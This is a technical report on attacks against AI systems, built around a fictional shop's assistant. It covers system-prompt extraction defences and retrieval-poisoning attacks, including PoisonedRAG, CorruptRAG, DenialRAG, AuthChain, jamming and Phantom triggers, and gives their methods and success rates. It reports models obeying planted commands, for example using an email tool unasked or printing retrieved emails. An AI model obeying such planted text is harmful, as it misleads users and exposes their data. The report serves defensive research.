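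Yang and colleagues' survey of live applications could test only the protections their developers already used. To test others, they built LeakBench, which has 50 prompts from real-world collections, 200 extraction requests for each model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how good the replies to ordinary questions were, both from 1 to 10. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

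| Protection | Prompt revealed (lower is better) | Quality of ordinary replies (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation (trained embeddings replace the prompt) | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec (vectors inside the model replace the prompt) | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA (Yang and colleagues' own method) | 1.40 | 7.13 |

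PromptKeeper barely improved on a plain instruction here, although Jiang and colleagues had found it highly effective on the same model. It did much better on the benchmark's other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but the quality of ordinary replies fell on all three. Yang and colleagues think the test has difficulty because ordinary replies to realistic prompts vary so much, a problem one would expect in a test that looks for the prompt's influence.

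LeakBench didn't include ProxyPrompt or AdvGuard. The methods most similar to ProxyPrompt, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, both protected the prompt well but made the application worse. Yang and colleagues also tried PromptObfuscation on three working agents. It preserved the behaviour of the one that played a character, but not that of the one with a long list of rules or the one that retrieved documents. Larkfield's assistant has rules and retrieves documents, so the shop would need to test ProxyPrompt carefully before relying on it.

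AREA keeps the readable prompt and adds trained embeddings after the instruction not to reveal it. Training pushes the model's attention towards that instruction, teaches the model to refuse extraction requests and penalizes changes to ordinary replies. AREA had the best balance in the table, but its inventors also designed the benchmark. It protected the prompt less well when they selected the attacker's best attempts by comparing them with the real prompt. Real attackers can't make that comparison, so this is a worst case, but the leaks in that test included paraphrases of the prompt's content.

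### What Larkfield should put in the prompt

None of these protections is reliable enough to guard a password or a payment. Larkfield can avoid most of the risk by deciding where to keep each piece of information.

| Content | Where it belongs | What happens if the prompt leaks |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's role, tone and permitted subjects | The prompt | A rival can copy the style |
| Rules for returns | The prompt or the retrieved policy | Nothing, because customers can already read them |
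| The £50 limit on automatic refunds | The prompt, so that the assistant can explain it, and the refund software, which enforces it | Customers learn the limit but can't exceed it |
| The key to the courier's tracking service | The server that contacts the courier | The key isn't there to steal |
| Customers' orders and addresses | A database that checks who is logged in | Other customers' details stay private |
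| This week's quiz answer | Software that checks guesses | The answer isn't there to reveal |

For example, a customer asks for a £70 refund, and the assistant sends the order number and amount to the refund software. The software checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and, because £70 is over the limit, refuses the refund unless a manager has approved it. The software would still refuse even if the customer extracted the whole prompt or convinced the model that a manager had agreed. The approval has to come from the manager's own account, because if the model could record approvals, a customer could trick it into recording a false one.

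OWASP recommends similar limits on what each agent can do. If Larkfield wanted an assistant to help managers approve refunds, it should run that assistant separately, with its own permissions, instead of giving the customer-facing assistant permissions for both jobs.

Moving the limit into software doesn't keep it secret, since customers can still infer it from which refunds go through. If Larkfield also had fraud rules that had to stay secret, such as which buying patterns lead to extra checks, it should keep them in a separate system that sends the assistant only a decision to proceed or pass the case to a person. The prompt would then contain little more than ordinary instructions for a shop assistant, and PromptKeeper or ProxyPrompt would probably cost Larkfield more than a leak. A company whose whole product is a carefully written prompt might reasonably decide that such a defense is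 worth the expense.

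## How poisoned documents change a retrieval system's answers

In retrieval poisoning, the attacker controls only some of the documents that a RAG system searches, so the attack depends on how the system uses those documents to produce an answer.

### From stored documents to an answer

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual stages. At Larkfield they would work like this:

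1. Splitting. The shop's software cuts each document into chunks. A very long chunk mixes several subjects, and a very short one can separate a rule from its exceptions.
2. Embedding. The software calculates an embedding for each chunk and stores it with the text, before any customer asks anything.
3. Comparing. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and calculates how similar it is to each chunk.
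4. Passing on the top k. The retriever selects the k chunks with the highest scores. Many systems select a larger group at first and let a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together, choose the final k.
5. Answering. The software puts the chosen chunks into the prompt with the question, and the language model writes a reply.

None of these steps checks whether a chunk is true. A similarity score mostly reflects what a passage is about, so a passage that gives the wrong deadline for returns can score as high as one that gives the right deadline.

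### Ranking five passages by hand

A common way to compare embeddings is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The cosine similarity between a question's embedding q and a passage's embedding d is (q · d) / (|q| |d|). The dot product q · d is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of q's numbers, and |d| is calculated the same way from d. The similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

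Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually. The invented ones below have three, which show how much a text is about returns, kettles and delivery. A customer asks how long they have to return a kettle, and the question's embedding is (4, 3, 0), with a length of 5. The returns policy's embedding is (12, 5, 0), with a length of 13. Their dot product is 4 × 12 + 3 × 5 + 0 × 0 = 63, so their cosine similarity is 63 / (5 × 13) = 0.97.

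| Passage | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted review with a false returns deadline | (8, 4, 1) | 9 | 44 | 0.98 |
| Returns policy | (12, 5, 0) | 13 | 63 | 0.97 |
| Kettle's product page | (5, 12, 0) | 13 | 56 | 0.86 |
| Honest review of the kettle | (0, 5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Delivery page | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 12 | 0.48 |

Before the attack, the top three results were the returns policy, the product page and the genuine review. The planted review now ranks first, and the genuine review drops out of the top three. The real policy is still in the prompt, so the prompt now contains two different deadlines, and the model could answer with either.

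The planted review only had to rank above the passage in third place. Larkfield could add a million pages about toasters and gift cards without changing the result. This is why a handful of planted texts can affect the answers drawn from a huge collection.

Some retrievers use the dot product without dividing by the embeddings' lengths. The planted review would then come third, which is still enough. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found dot products particularly vulnerable because they give attackers more room to optimize. An attacker who can calculate embeddings can raise a dot product by lengthening the passage's embedding as well as turning it towards the question.

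### The two conditions

Getting into the prompt is only half of the attack. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the retriever selects it for the target question. The generation condition is that, once in the prompt, it leads the model to the attacker's answer. For a single planted text,

P(attack works) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer, given that it was retrieved)

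If the two probabilities are 90% and 50%, the attack works 45% of the time.

The conditions can conflict. A planted text that only repeated the customer's question would rank very high but give the model no answer to use, while a convincing false passage might use different words from the question and rank too low for the model to read it.

### How PoisonedRAG builds its texts

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses M target questions Q₁ to Q_M and a false answer Rᵢ for each, then adds N texts per question to the collection. The formal objective is to choose the planted texts Γ that maximize

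(1/M) Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

- D is the original collection, and D ∪ Γ is the collection after the attack.
- E(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ) is the set of k texts that the retriever selects for question Qᵢ.
- LLM(…) is the model's answer to the question, given those texts.
- 1[…] equals 1 if that answer matches the attacker's and 0 if it doesn't.

In words, the attacker wants the highest possible success rate over the target questions. The attacker can't solve this directly because, in this setting, they can neither read the collection nor query the model. Zou and colleagues therefore divide each planted text P into one part for each condition:

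P = S ⊕ I

The sign ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. I is a short false passage meant to satisfy the generation condition, and S is meant to get the whole text retrieved. A language model writes I, and the attacker checks that a model given only I produces the false answer. Producing a passage that passed this check took one to three attempts on average.

There are two versions of S. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and can't even send it questions, which is stricter than the usual meaning of "black-box". S is then simply the target question, since nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, perhaps because the system uses a public one, and looks for

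S = argmax Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T are the parts of the retriever that embed questions and texts, Sim is the similarity measure, and argmax means the candidate S′ with the highest score. An algorithm replaces pieces of S step by step to raise that score. The attacker still has no access to the language model.

### What the experiments found

Zou and colleagues used three public question sets, each with its own collection of texts: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). They chose 100 target questions from each set, planted five texts per question and had the retriever pass five texts to the language model for each question. They tested three retrievers (Contriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and ANCE) and eight language models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna.

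With the original Contriever, the black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 99% of the target questions, depending on the model and the question set. Changing the retriever or the similarity measure made little difference. The white-box version had no consistent advantage. For example, on HotpotQA with PaLM 2, it succeeded on 94% of the questions, against 99% for the black-box version. This may be because replacing words to improve the text's ranking damages its meaning.

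They also tested each part of the planted text alone on PaLM 2 and compared the attack with planting an instruction to give the false answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts, black-box | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| The question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| The false passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| An instruction | 62% | 93% | 71% |

Documents containing only the question almost always ranked in the top five retrieved but hardly ever changed the answer. Documents containing only the false passage did surprisingly well, and on HotpotQA adding the question was unnecessary, because a passage written to answer a question tends to resemble it.

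Of 1,000 questions that the black-box attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none got a different answer because of it. The attack is therefore hard to notice, since a shop that spot-checked its assistant with ordinary questions would find nothing wrong.

### What the 90% depends on

Planting five texts when the system retrieves five favours the attacker, because the planted texts can fill every place. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, criticizes this design for not testing whether a system can reason about conflicting evidence. In an appendix to the earlier version of *PoisonedRAG*, from 2024, Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on Natural Questions 48% of the time when one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with all five.

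So one false text beside four others still produced the false answer about half the time. Newer models don't seem much better at resisting this. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single PoisonedRAG text per question, with five texts retrieved. Across the three question sets, the attack succeeded 40% to 66% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 30% to 46% on GPT-5.5. It succeeded slightly less often on the older GPT-4o, at 25% to 44%. Attacks designed to work with one document succeed more often. These figures may be somewhat too high, because any reply containing the false answer counted as a success, even if it mentioned the answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked their own results by hand, the success rate differed by at most five percentage points for the black-box attack, but more recent models may be more likely to discuss a conflict between documents.

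The number of texts with correct answers in the collection also affects how often the attack succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the black-box attack on Natural Questions, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 97% in the original study. The retriever selected the planted texts equally often in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the language model or the judge. They then added more texts with correct answers to the collection, and the success rate fell to 11%. On HotpotQA, the same change cut it from 81% to 20%. The planted texts made up about half as many of the retrieved texts as before, but the success rate fell by more than half, so the correct texts in the prompt must also have helped the model answer correctly.

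This suggests that obscure questions are the easiest targets. If Larkfield states its returns deadline on forty product pages, a planted review competes with all of them. If only one old page explains whether customers can return a kettle after descaling it, a few planted reviews could easily outnumber it.

The attacker also has to know which questions people will ask, though not their exact wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, the black-box attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Guessing the questions is easy if the target is a shop's system, but it would be much harder for a system that handles long, unusual requests. The experiments covered only questions with short factual answers.

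The biggest assumption is that the attacker can write to the collection. An attacker can do this by editing Wikipedia, publishing a website that the system collects, or working inside the company. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. At Larkfield, anyone who can post a review can write to the collection, but only staff can change the returns policy. If Larkfield kept reviews out of the collection used for policy questions, the system could not retrieve the planted review when answering those questions.

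Real systems also process documents more than these experiments did. *Confundo* (2026) points out that splitting can break up a planted text and make the pieces harder to retrieve. A reranker is another obstacle. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the black-box attack on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B as the language model. It succeeded 72.6% of the time without a reranker, 34.8% with one reranker and 31.6% with another. They had trained the rerankers only on ordinary documents, but they also attached the question to every candidate text, which removed the advantage planted texts get from repeating it. A reranker used without that step might help less.

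### Corrupting retrieval alone

Two years before PoisonedRAG's publication at USENIX Security, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, had attacked the retriever without trying to control any answer. Their attacker doesn't choose particular questions. The aim is a passage a that the retriever selects for as many questions as possible:

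a = argmax (1/|Q|) Σᵢ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a′)

Here Q is a set of sample questions, E_q and E_p embed questions and passages, and a′ is a candidate passage. The attack starts with an ordinary passage and replaces its tokens one at a time, using the retriever's gradients to find replacements that raise the average score. To produce several passages, it groups questions with similar embeddings and makes one passage for each group.

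An attack counted as a success when at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for a question the attacker had not seen. On Natural Questions, one passage succeeded for 84% of questions with the retriever Contriever, and ten succeeded for 98%. Retrievers trained on pairs of questions and matching passages were much harder to attack. With 50 passages, the success rate was 34% on ANCE and 19% on DPR, but with 500 it reached at least 50% on every retriever in the main test. When 50 passages made for general questions were planted in a collection of financial documents, at least one reached the top 20 for 94% of questions.

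The attack requires the weights of the exact retriever, because passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another. The passages also had no effect on BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. Combining embedding search with keyword search may therefore help. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a different attack got its planted texts retrieved together 38% of the time when the system used only embeddings, and never when it also used keywords.

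The optimized passages are mostly nonsense, so they fail the generation condition. When Zou and colleagues tried this attack against a full RAG system, the retriever selected the passages almost every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer for only 1% to 3% of questions. The passages can still do damage by pushing useful documents out of the prompt. They can also spread misinformation through a search engine, where people read the results themselves. When each passage began with a fixed line of misinformation, ten passages reached the top 20 for about 60% of questions.

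### Why models follow retrieved text

The generation condition is easier to meet because RAG systems are designed to answer from retrieved texts rather than from what the model learned in training. Developers use RAG because that knowledge may be out of date or may never have included the facts in question. A model that ignored Larkfield's returns policy in favour of what shops usually do would be of little use to Larkfield. Developers often write this behaviour into the prompt too. In PoisonedRAG's experiments, the prompt included instructions to answer from the retrieved texts and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer, so a model that repeated a planted falsehood was following its instructions.

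Models also follow documents without being told to. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one sentence with a false answer before each of 450 factual questions and gave no other instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so 98% of the time. Most of the models followed the false sentence almost as often on well-known subjects, which suggests that they weren't following it only because they didn't know the facts.

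Earlier studies seemed to disagree about how often a false document changes a model's answer. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their original answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the false text. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in a real passage, leaving details that still fitted the original name, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gives much the same explanation. If this explanation is right, modern attackers have an advantage, because a language model can write a coherent false passage in seconds.

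Outdated documents can also change a system's answers without an attacker. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), they overrode correct answers in 16 of 66 cases for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for a Claude model.

### When a model resists

Models sometimes reject a document, and the most useful tests also check whether they accept correct ones. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) wrote 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and sports records, then altered the answers in the accompanying documents. When a model's own answer, given without the document, was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When the model's own answer was wrong and the document was right, both switched about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus's lower rate with wrong documents didn't come from ignoring documents in general.

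The model was more likely to reject a document's claim when it assigned a high probability to its own answer or when the document's error was large. GPT-4o accepted a maximum dose of one drug that was 1.5 times the true figure, but not one that was ten times too high. A patient would also miss the smaller error, so this is little comfort. Large errors were not always rejected either, as GPT-4o accepted a speed-skating record that was ten times too long.

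Jeripity Venkata found that it also matters whether a model sees the false sentence before or after answering the question. Claude followed the sentence 99% of the time when it saw it before answering and 85% when it saw it afterward. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 98% and 84%. When models had already answered, familiar facts were harder to override than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence on 85% of questions about the least popular third of subjects and 54% of those about the most popular third. Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect. The five models then followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

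That instruction wouldn't help Larkfield, though. The model didn't learn the shop's returns deadline in training, so it can only compare the planted review with the shop's real policy. Researchers call a contradiction between documents an inter-context conflict, and one between a document and the model's training a context-memory conflict. Most of the evidence on resistance concerns context-memory conflicts, so it applies more to a chatbot answering general questions than to one answering from a company's private documents.

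It's also unclear whether developers could make a model more sceptical by changing its internals. Researchers have identified some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that seem to favour the context and others that seem to favour memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports later work showing that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between context and memory changes slightly, so adjusting a head may not reliably push the model in either direction.

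### False claims and planted instructions

A poisoned document can contain a false claim (such as the wrong returns deadline), an instruction to the model, or both. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) note that either can be a short piece of an otherwise harmless passage.

False claims and planted instructions both have to be retrieved before they can affect an answer, but some tests of planted instructions have neglected this step. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) points out that earlier work had left out the reranker. In the reranker experiment by Yang and colleagues, the success rate of a planted instruction fell from 67.2% to 2.4% or 4.6%, a much larger drop than for PoisonedRAG's false claims. A reranker compares each document closely with the user's question, and a command to the assistant doesn't read like an answer to it.

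Training a model to obey only authorized sources addresses planted commands but not false claims, and Zhurekbay and colleagues' results fit this distinction. An instruction-style text succeeded 91% to 99% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 53% to 57% on GPT-5.5, a drop of about 40 percentage points. For PoisonedRAG's plain false claims, the drop was only 9 to 20 points. This difference is what one would expect if developers had made more progress against planted commands than against planted falsehoods, but comparing two versions of one company's model can't establish the cause.

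Planted instructions can do wider damage than false claims because they can tell an agent to use its tools or send data somewhere, as some have in real products. A false claim usually changes only an answer, but the model may also act on it. If Larkfield's assistant can start refunds, a false deadline could make it refund a kettle returned months too late, without any planted command.

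## Single-document, answer-blocking and triggered poisoning

PoisonedRAG normally plants five texts per question, which isn't always possible. Larkfield might accept only one review per customer, and five similar reviews of the same kettle would look odd. Some later attacks use a single document, which has to change the answer even though the prompt also contains unpoisoned documents. Others use one document to stop the assistant from answering, or to make it misbehave whenever a question contains a chosen word.

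### Presenting the right answer as outdated

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called CorruptRAG. The planted text begins with the target question, as in PoisonedRAG, then presents the right answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as the latest information. The attacker therefore has to know the right answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. If Larkfield gives customers 30 days to return a kettle, a planted review could state that older pages still mention 30 days but the shop now allows 90.

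Calling the accurate pages outdated gives the model a way to reconcile them with the poisoned text. A plain false claim contradicts those pages, and the model may follow the majority. Adding more accurate pages helps less when the poisoned text calls them outdated, because they can all be genuine and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by giving the system extra correct information. The success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell from 97% to 80%.

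With five texts in the prompt, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across three question sets and four OpenAI models up to GPT-4o, compared with 52% to 83% for a single PoisonedRAG text. But when Zhang and colleagues examined 50 questions without any attack, most had fewer than three relevant texts among the top five. So often only one or two texts contradicted the planted one.

### Covering the whole question

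AuthChain (Chang, Li and colleagues, *One Shot Dominance*, 2025) starts from three reasons why a single false text tends to fail. Models favour answers that several documents repeat, they favour answers that match what they learned in training, and a question pasted into a document looks unnatural.

The attacker has a language model pick out what the question asks for, the people or things it mentions and how they are related. The model then writes a passage that covers these, checks it for gaps and revises it. Finally, it adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution, which are meant to outweigh the target model's own knowledge.

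Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a kettle they bought with a gift card and have already descaled. Larkfield's genuine pages might cover gift cards, descaling and returns separately. A planted review that covered all three would match the question better than any one of those pages, and the assistant could answer from it alone.

Across six models, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one document, so its high rate fits the idea that a complete answer in one document is more effective than pieces scattered across several. But PoisonedRAG's false passages also did best on HotpotQA, so that dataset's questions may just be easier to attack.

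### Naming the right answer and denying it

The DenialRAG attack, by Zhurekbay and colleagues, plants text that mentions the right answer and presents it as a mistake. In one example, a television season has 23 episodes, but the planted passage says it has 24 and attributes the figure of 23 to summaries that counted a two-part finale as one episode. This gives the model an explanation for why accurate documents have a different number.

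Zhurekbay and colleagues changed parts of the passage to see which ones mattered. These are averages over four models and three question sets:

| Planted passage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 75.3% |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 70.7% |
| Denial that doesn't name the right answer | 66.5% |
| Denial moved to the end | 63.3% |
| No denial | 58.2% |

A single sentence of denial accounts for much of the gain. On the two small models tested for this, honest documents had little effect once the planted one was in the prompt. On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on 87% of questions when the planted document was the only one, and on 93% when 19 honest ones accompanied it. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 86% and 83%.

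### How the three compare on newer models

Zhurekbay and colleagues also ran the earlier attacks under the same conditions, with one planted text per question. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| Model | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 84% | 69% |
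| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% |

On GPT-5.5, appealing to authority or denying the right answer worked no better than PoisonedRAG's plain false claim, but presenting the right answer as outdated worked almost twice as well. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can use what it learned in training to check a denial, but not to check whether the answer has changed since. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

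The scoring may also favour some attacks, since a reply that mentioned the false answer counted as a success even if it also gave the right one. Planted texts that mention both answers, as in CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, probably lead to more replies that do the same.

Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 46% for CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, about half the 87% average that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same version of the attack on the same three question sets. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, which removes some easy targets but may not explain the whole gap.

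The size of the collection also matters. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an invented event that made the old answer obsolete with the backing of several authorities, and reports success rates of 61% to 91% on four small models. But for Natural Questions, the retriever searched only 115 to 127 honest passages, out of 2.7 million in the full collection. It also searched 100 planted texts, one per question, so nearly half of the collection was false. Poisoning is much easier under these conditions than in a real collection.

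### Making the assistant refuse

An attacker may want the assistant to give no answer. A restaurant owner, for example, might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming. One planted "blocker" document makes the system reply that it lacks the information, or that answering would be unsafe or misleading, even though the honest documents containing the answer are usually still in the prompt.

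The simplest blocker is an instruction to ignore everything else and refuse. Shafran and colleagues also developed one that contains no instruction. It consists of the target question followed by meaningless text, which the attacker improves by trial and error. In each round, the attacker tries random replacements for one token, puts each version into the collection, asks the question and keeps the version b with the highest

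sim(E(A_b), E(R))

Here A_b is the system's answer when version b is in the collection, R is a typical refusal, E turns a text into an embedding and sim measures similarity. The attack keeps the version whose answer is closest to a refusal.

The attacker doesn't need to know which model or retriever the system uses, but does need to query it repeatedly. In the experiments, each round tested 32 replacements and an attack took about 160 rounds on average, or roughly 5,000 queries for one blocker. The attack also requires the system to index every edit. Larkfield would probably notice a customer who revised a review thousands of times.

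These blockers stopped six small open models from answering 28% to 73% of the questions they had answered before. Planted instructions often blocked more, up to 90% in some tests, but they work only on models that follow commands in documents. Blockers built for one model rarely worked on another. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they blocked at most 13% of questions.

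Surprisingly, gibberish can override four honest documents. Shafran and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the blocker works only by displacing an honest document. Including more honest documents does weaken the attack somewhat. Its success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 72% with three documents in the prompt to 26% with ten.

Safety training may be part of the reason. Among three small models that Shafran and colleagues compared, the one that a safety benchmark rated most trustworthy was the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately exploits the same tendency. The planted text contains a jailbreak attempt that is meant to fail. The model refuses in response, so the customer gets no answer to a harmless question.

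### Misbehaving when a chosen word appears

All the attacks so far target particular questions. In *Phantom* (2024), Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues instead choose a trigger, such as a brand name, and plant one document that should affect every question containing the trigger and no others.

Repeating the trigger in the document didn't work, because the retriever never ranked the document highly enough. The attack instead searches for a passage p that makes this quantity as low as possible:

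L = (1/n) Σⱼ [sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ + trigger)]

Here the qⱼ are n ordinary questions, and qⱼ + trigger is the same question with the trigger added. If the passage has a similarity of 0.3 to a question without the trigger and 0.8 with it, that question contributes −0.5. A low L means the trigger largely determines whether the retriever selects the passage.

The passage also contains a command to the model, which makes it a planted instruction and not just a false claim. Some models obeyed the command as written. For others, the attacker had to add a string of tokens that overcame their training, and this required access to the models' weights.

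Chaudhari and colleagues tested four small open models, using three triggers for each aim and 25 questions per trigger. When commanded to express hatred of a brand or person, the models did so 80% to 96% of the time, and never without the attack. When commanded to refuse, they did so 67% to 100% of the time, but they had already refused 7% to 57% of the questions without the attack. Gemma-7B's refusals on questions about Spotify rose only from 57% to 67%.

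The rates also cover only cases where the retriever selected the planted document. With "amazon" as the trigger, Llama-3-8B expressed hatred in 88% of those cases, but the retriever missed the document for 9.3% of questions. The overall success rate was therefore about 80% (0.88 × 0.907).

Other commands could do more damage. In 64% of cases, Llama-3-8B used an email tool that the user hadn't asked it to use. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the attack on ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from files on the user's own computer, without knowing which retriever it used. One planted document made it express hatred of Xbox. Another made it print the emails it had retrieved when a question contained the word "credit". These demonstrations didn't measure success rates, but they show that the attack can work outside a laboratory system.

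BadRAG, a related method that also uses triggers, can block answers with handwritten documents stating that everything in the prompt is private. It needs enough of these documents to dominate the prompt, and Shafran and colleagues found it completely ineffective with only one.

### How far each attack reaches and who would notice

A blocker affects very little besides its target question. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the retriever never selected one for a different question. In one version of CorruptRAG, a language model rewrites the poisoned document as an ordinary statement of fact so that it can also affect related questions, such as whether a kettle can be returned after 60 days. A triggered document affects many more questions, because a trigger such as "kettle" might appear in a large share of all the questions a kitchen shop receives.

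Some of these documents are easy to spot on inspection. CorruptRAG, DenialRAG and the jamming blockers copy the target question. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *CamoDocs* that this leaves traces in the wording and the embedding that make a document easy to filter. The optimized blockers are also gibberish. Their average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 291, against 16 for legitimate documents. AuthChain doesn't copy the question, and its passages had about half the perplexity of PoisonedRAG's.

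A customer can check a false deadline against the returns policy, but a refusal gives them nothing to check, and assistants often refuse for ordinary reasons. A customer would easily notice an assistant suddenly expressing hatred of a brand, but the shop would miss it in testing unless its tests happened to include the trigger.

| Attack | Aim | Planted documents | What the attacker needs | Success in its original tests | Success in tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues |
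|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | A chosen wrong answer | One per question | The question and the right answer | 84–98% | 36–91% |
| AuthChain | A chosen wrong answer | One per question | The question | 78–87% (averages over models) | 29–87% |
| DenialRAG | A chosen wrong answer | One per question | The question and the right answer | 31–94% | Same tests |
| ToxicRAG | A chosen wrong answer | One per question | The question | 61–91% (reduced collections) | Not tested |
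| Jamming without instructions | No answer | One per question | The exact question and thousands of queries | 28–73% | Not tested |
| Phantom | A refusal or a hostile opinion | One per trigger | The retriever's weights and sometimes the model's | 67–100% for refusals, 80–96% for opinions | Not tested |

Readers can't rank these attacks by their original results, because the jamming figures leave out questions the system couldn't answer anyway, the Phantom figures leave out retrieval failures, and the models range from small open ones to GPT-5.5. Only the last column compares attacks under the same conditions.

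### What survives in a real system

Most of these experiments index the planted text exactly as the attacker wrote it. *Confundo* tests planted text that is part of a longer document, which the system splits into 128-token chunks. AuthChain was the most successful earlier attack in these tests, but with Llama-3-8B it succeeded on only 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books.

Length probably explains part of this. AuthChain's passages averaged 115 words in these tests, or about 140 tokens, so a typical one couldn't fit into a single 128-token chunk. Shorter texts can be cut too. If chunks don't overlap, a 100-token text that begins at a random point stays whole only 23% of the time, because it must start in one of the first 29 of a chunk's 128 positions. But a fragment may still do harm. Cui and Liu warn that a short poisoned phrase can remain effective after a system splits its documents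 again differently.

Customers also word their questions in ways the attacker didn't expect. In *Confundo*'s tests, slightly rewording the questions cut the success of earlier attacks by 40% to 50%. Other studies found smaller effects. Using Natural Questions and GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues found that rewording lowered CorruptRAG's success rate from 97% to 91%, and Zhurekbay and colleagues found that it lowered DenialRAG's from 84% to 76%. These two studies didn't hide the planted text in a longer document, so it may have matched the original question more closely.

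Jamming is more fragile. The optimized blockers stopped the system from answering at most 16% of reworded questions, even though the retriever still selected most of the blockers. When Shafran and colleagues had a language model rewrite the blockers, success fell below 10%. But they consider rewriting every indexed document unrealistic, since it would be expensive and could make legitimate documents less useful.

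Splitting text into chunks gives Larkfield little protection, because a customer review is usually short enough to fit in one chunk. *Confundo* also shows that attackers who plan for splitting and rewording can keep most of an attack's effect.

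## Defences against poisoned retrieval

Larkfield could keep a planted review out of the collection, filter it out after retrieval, limit its effect on the answer, or trace and delete it after a customer complains. Researchers have studied the attacks more than the defences. Mu and colleagues counted 28.4% of the research on RAG security as being about data poisoning attacks and 14.9% as being about general defence frameworks.

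### Controlling what enters the collection

Larkfield could keep reviews out of policy answers by labelling every document by type when it arrives and having its software search only staff-written pages for policy questions. The shop would still need reviews to answer other questions, such as whether a kettle is noisy, so those answers would still carry some risk.

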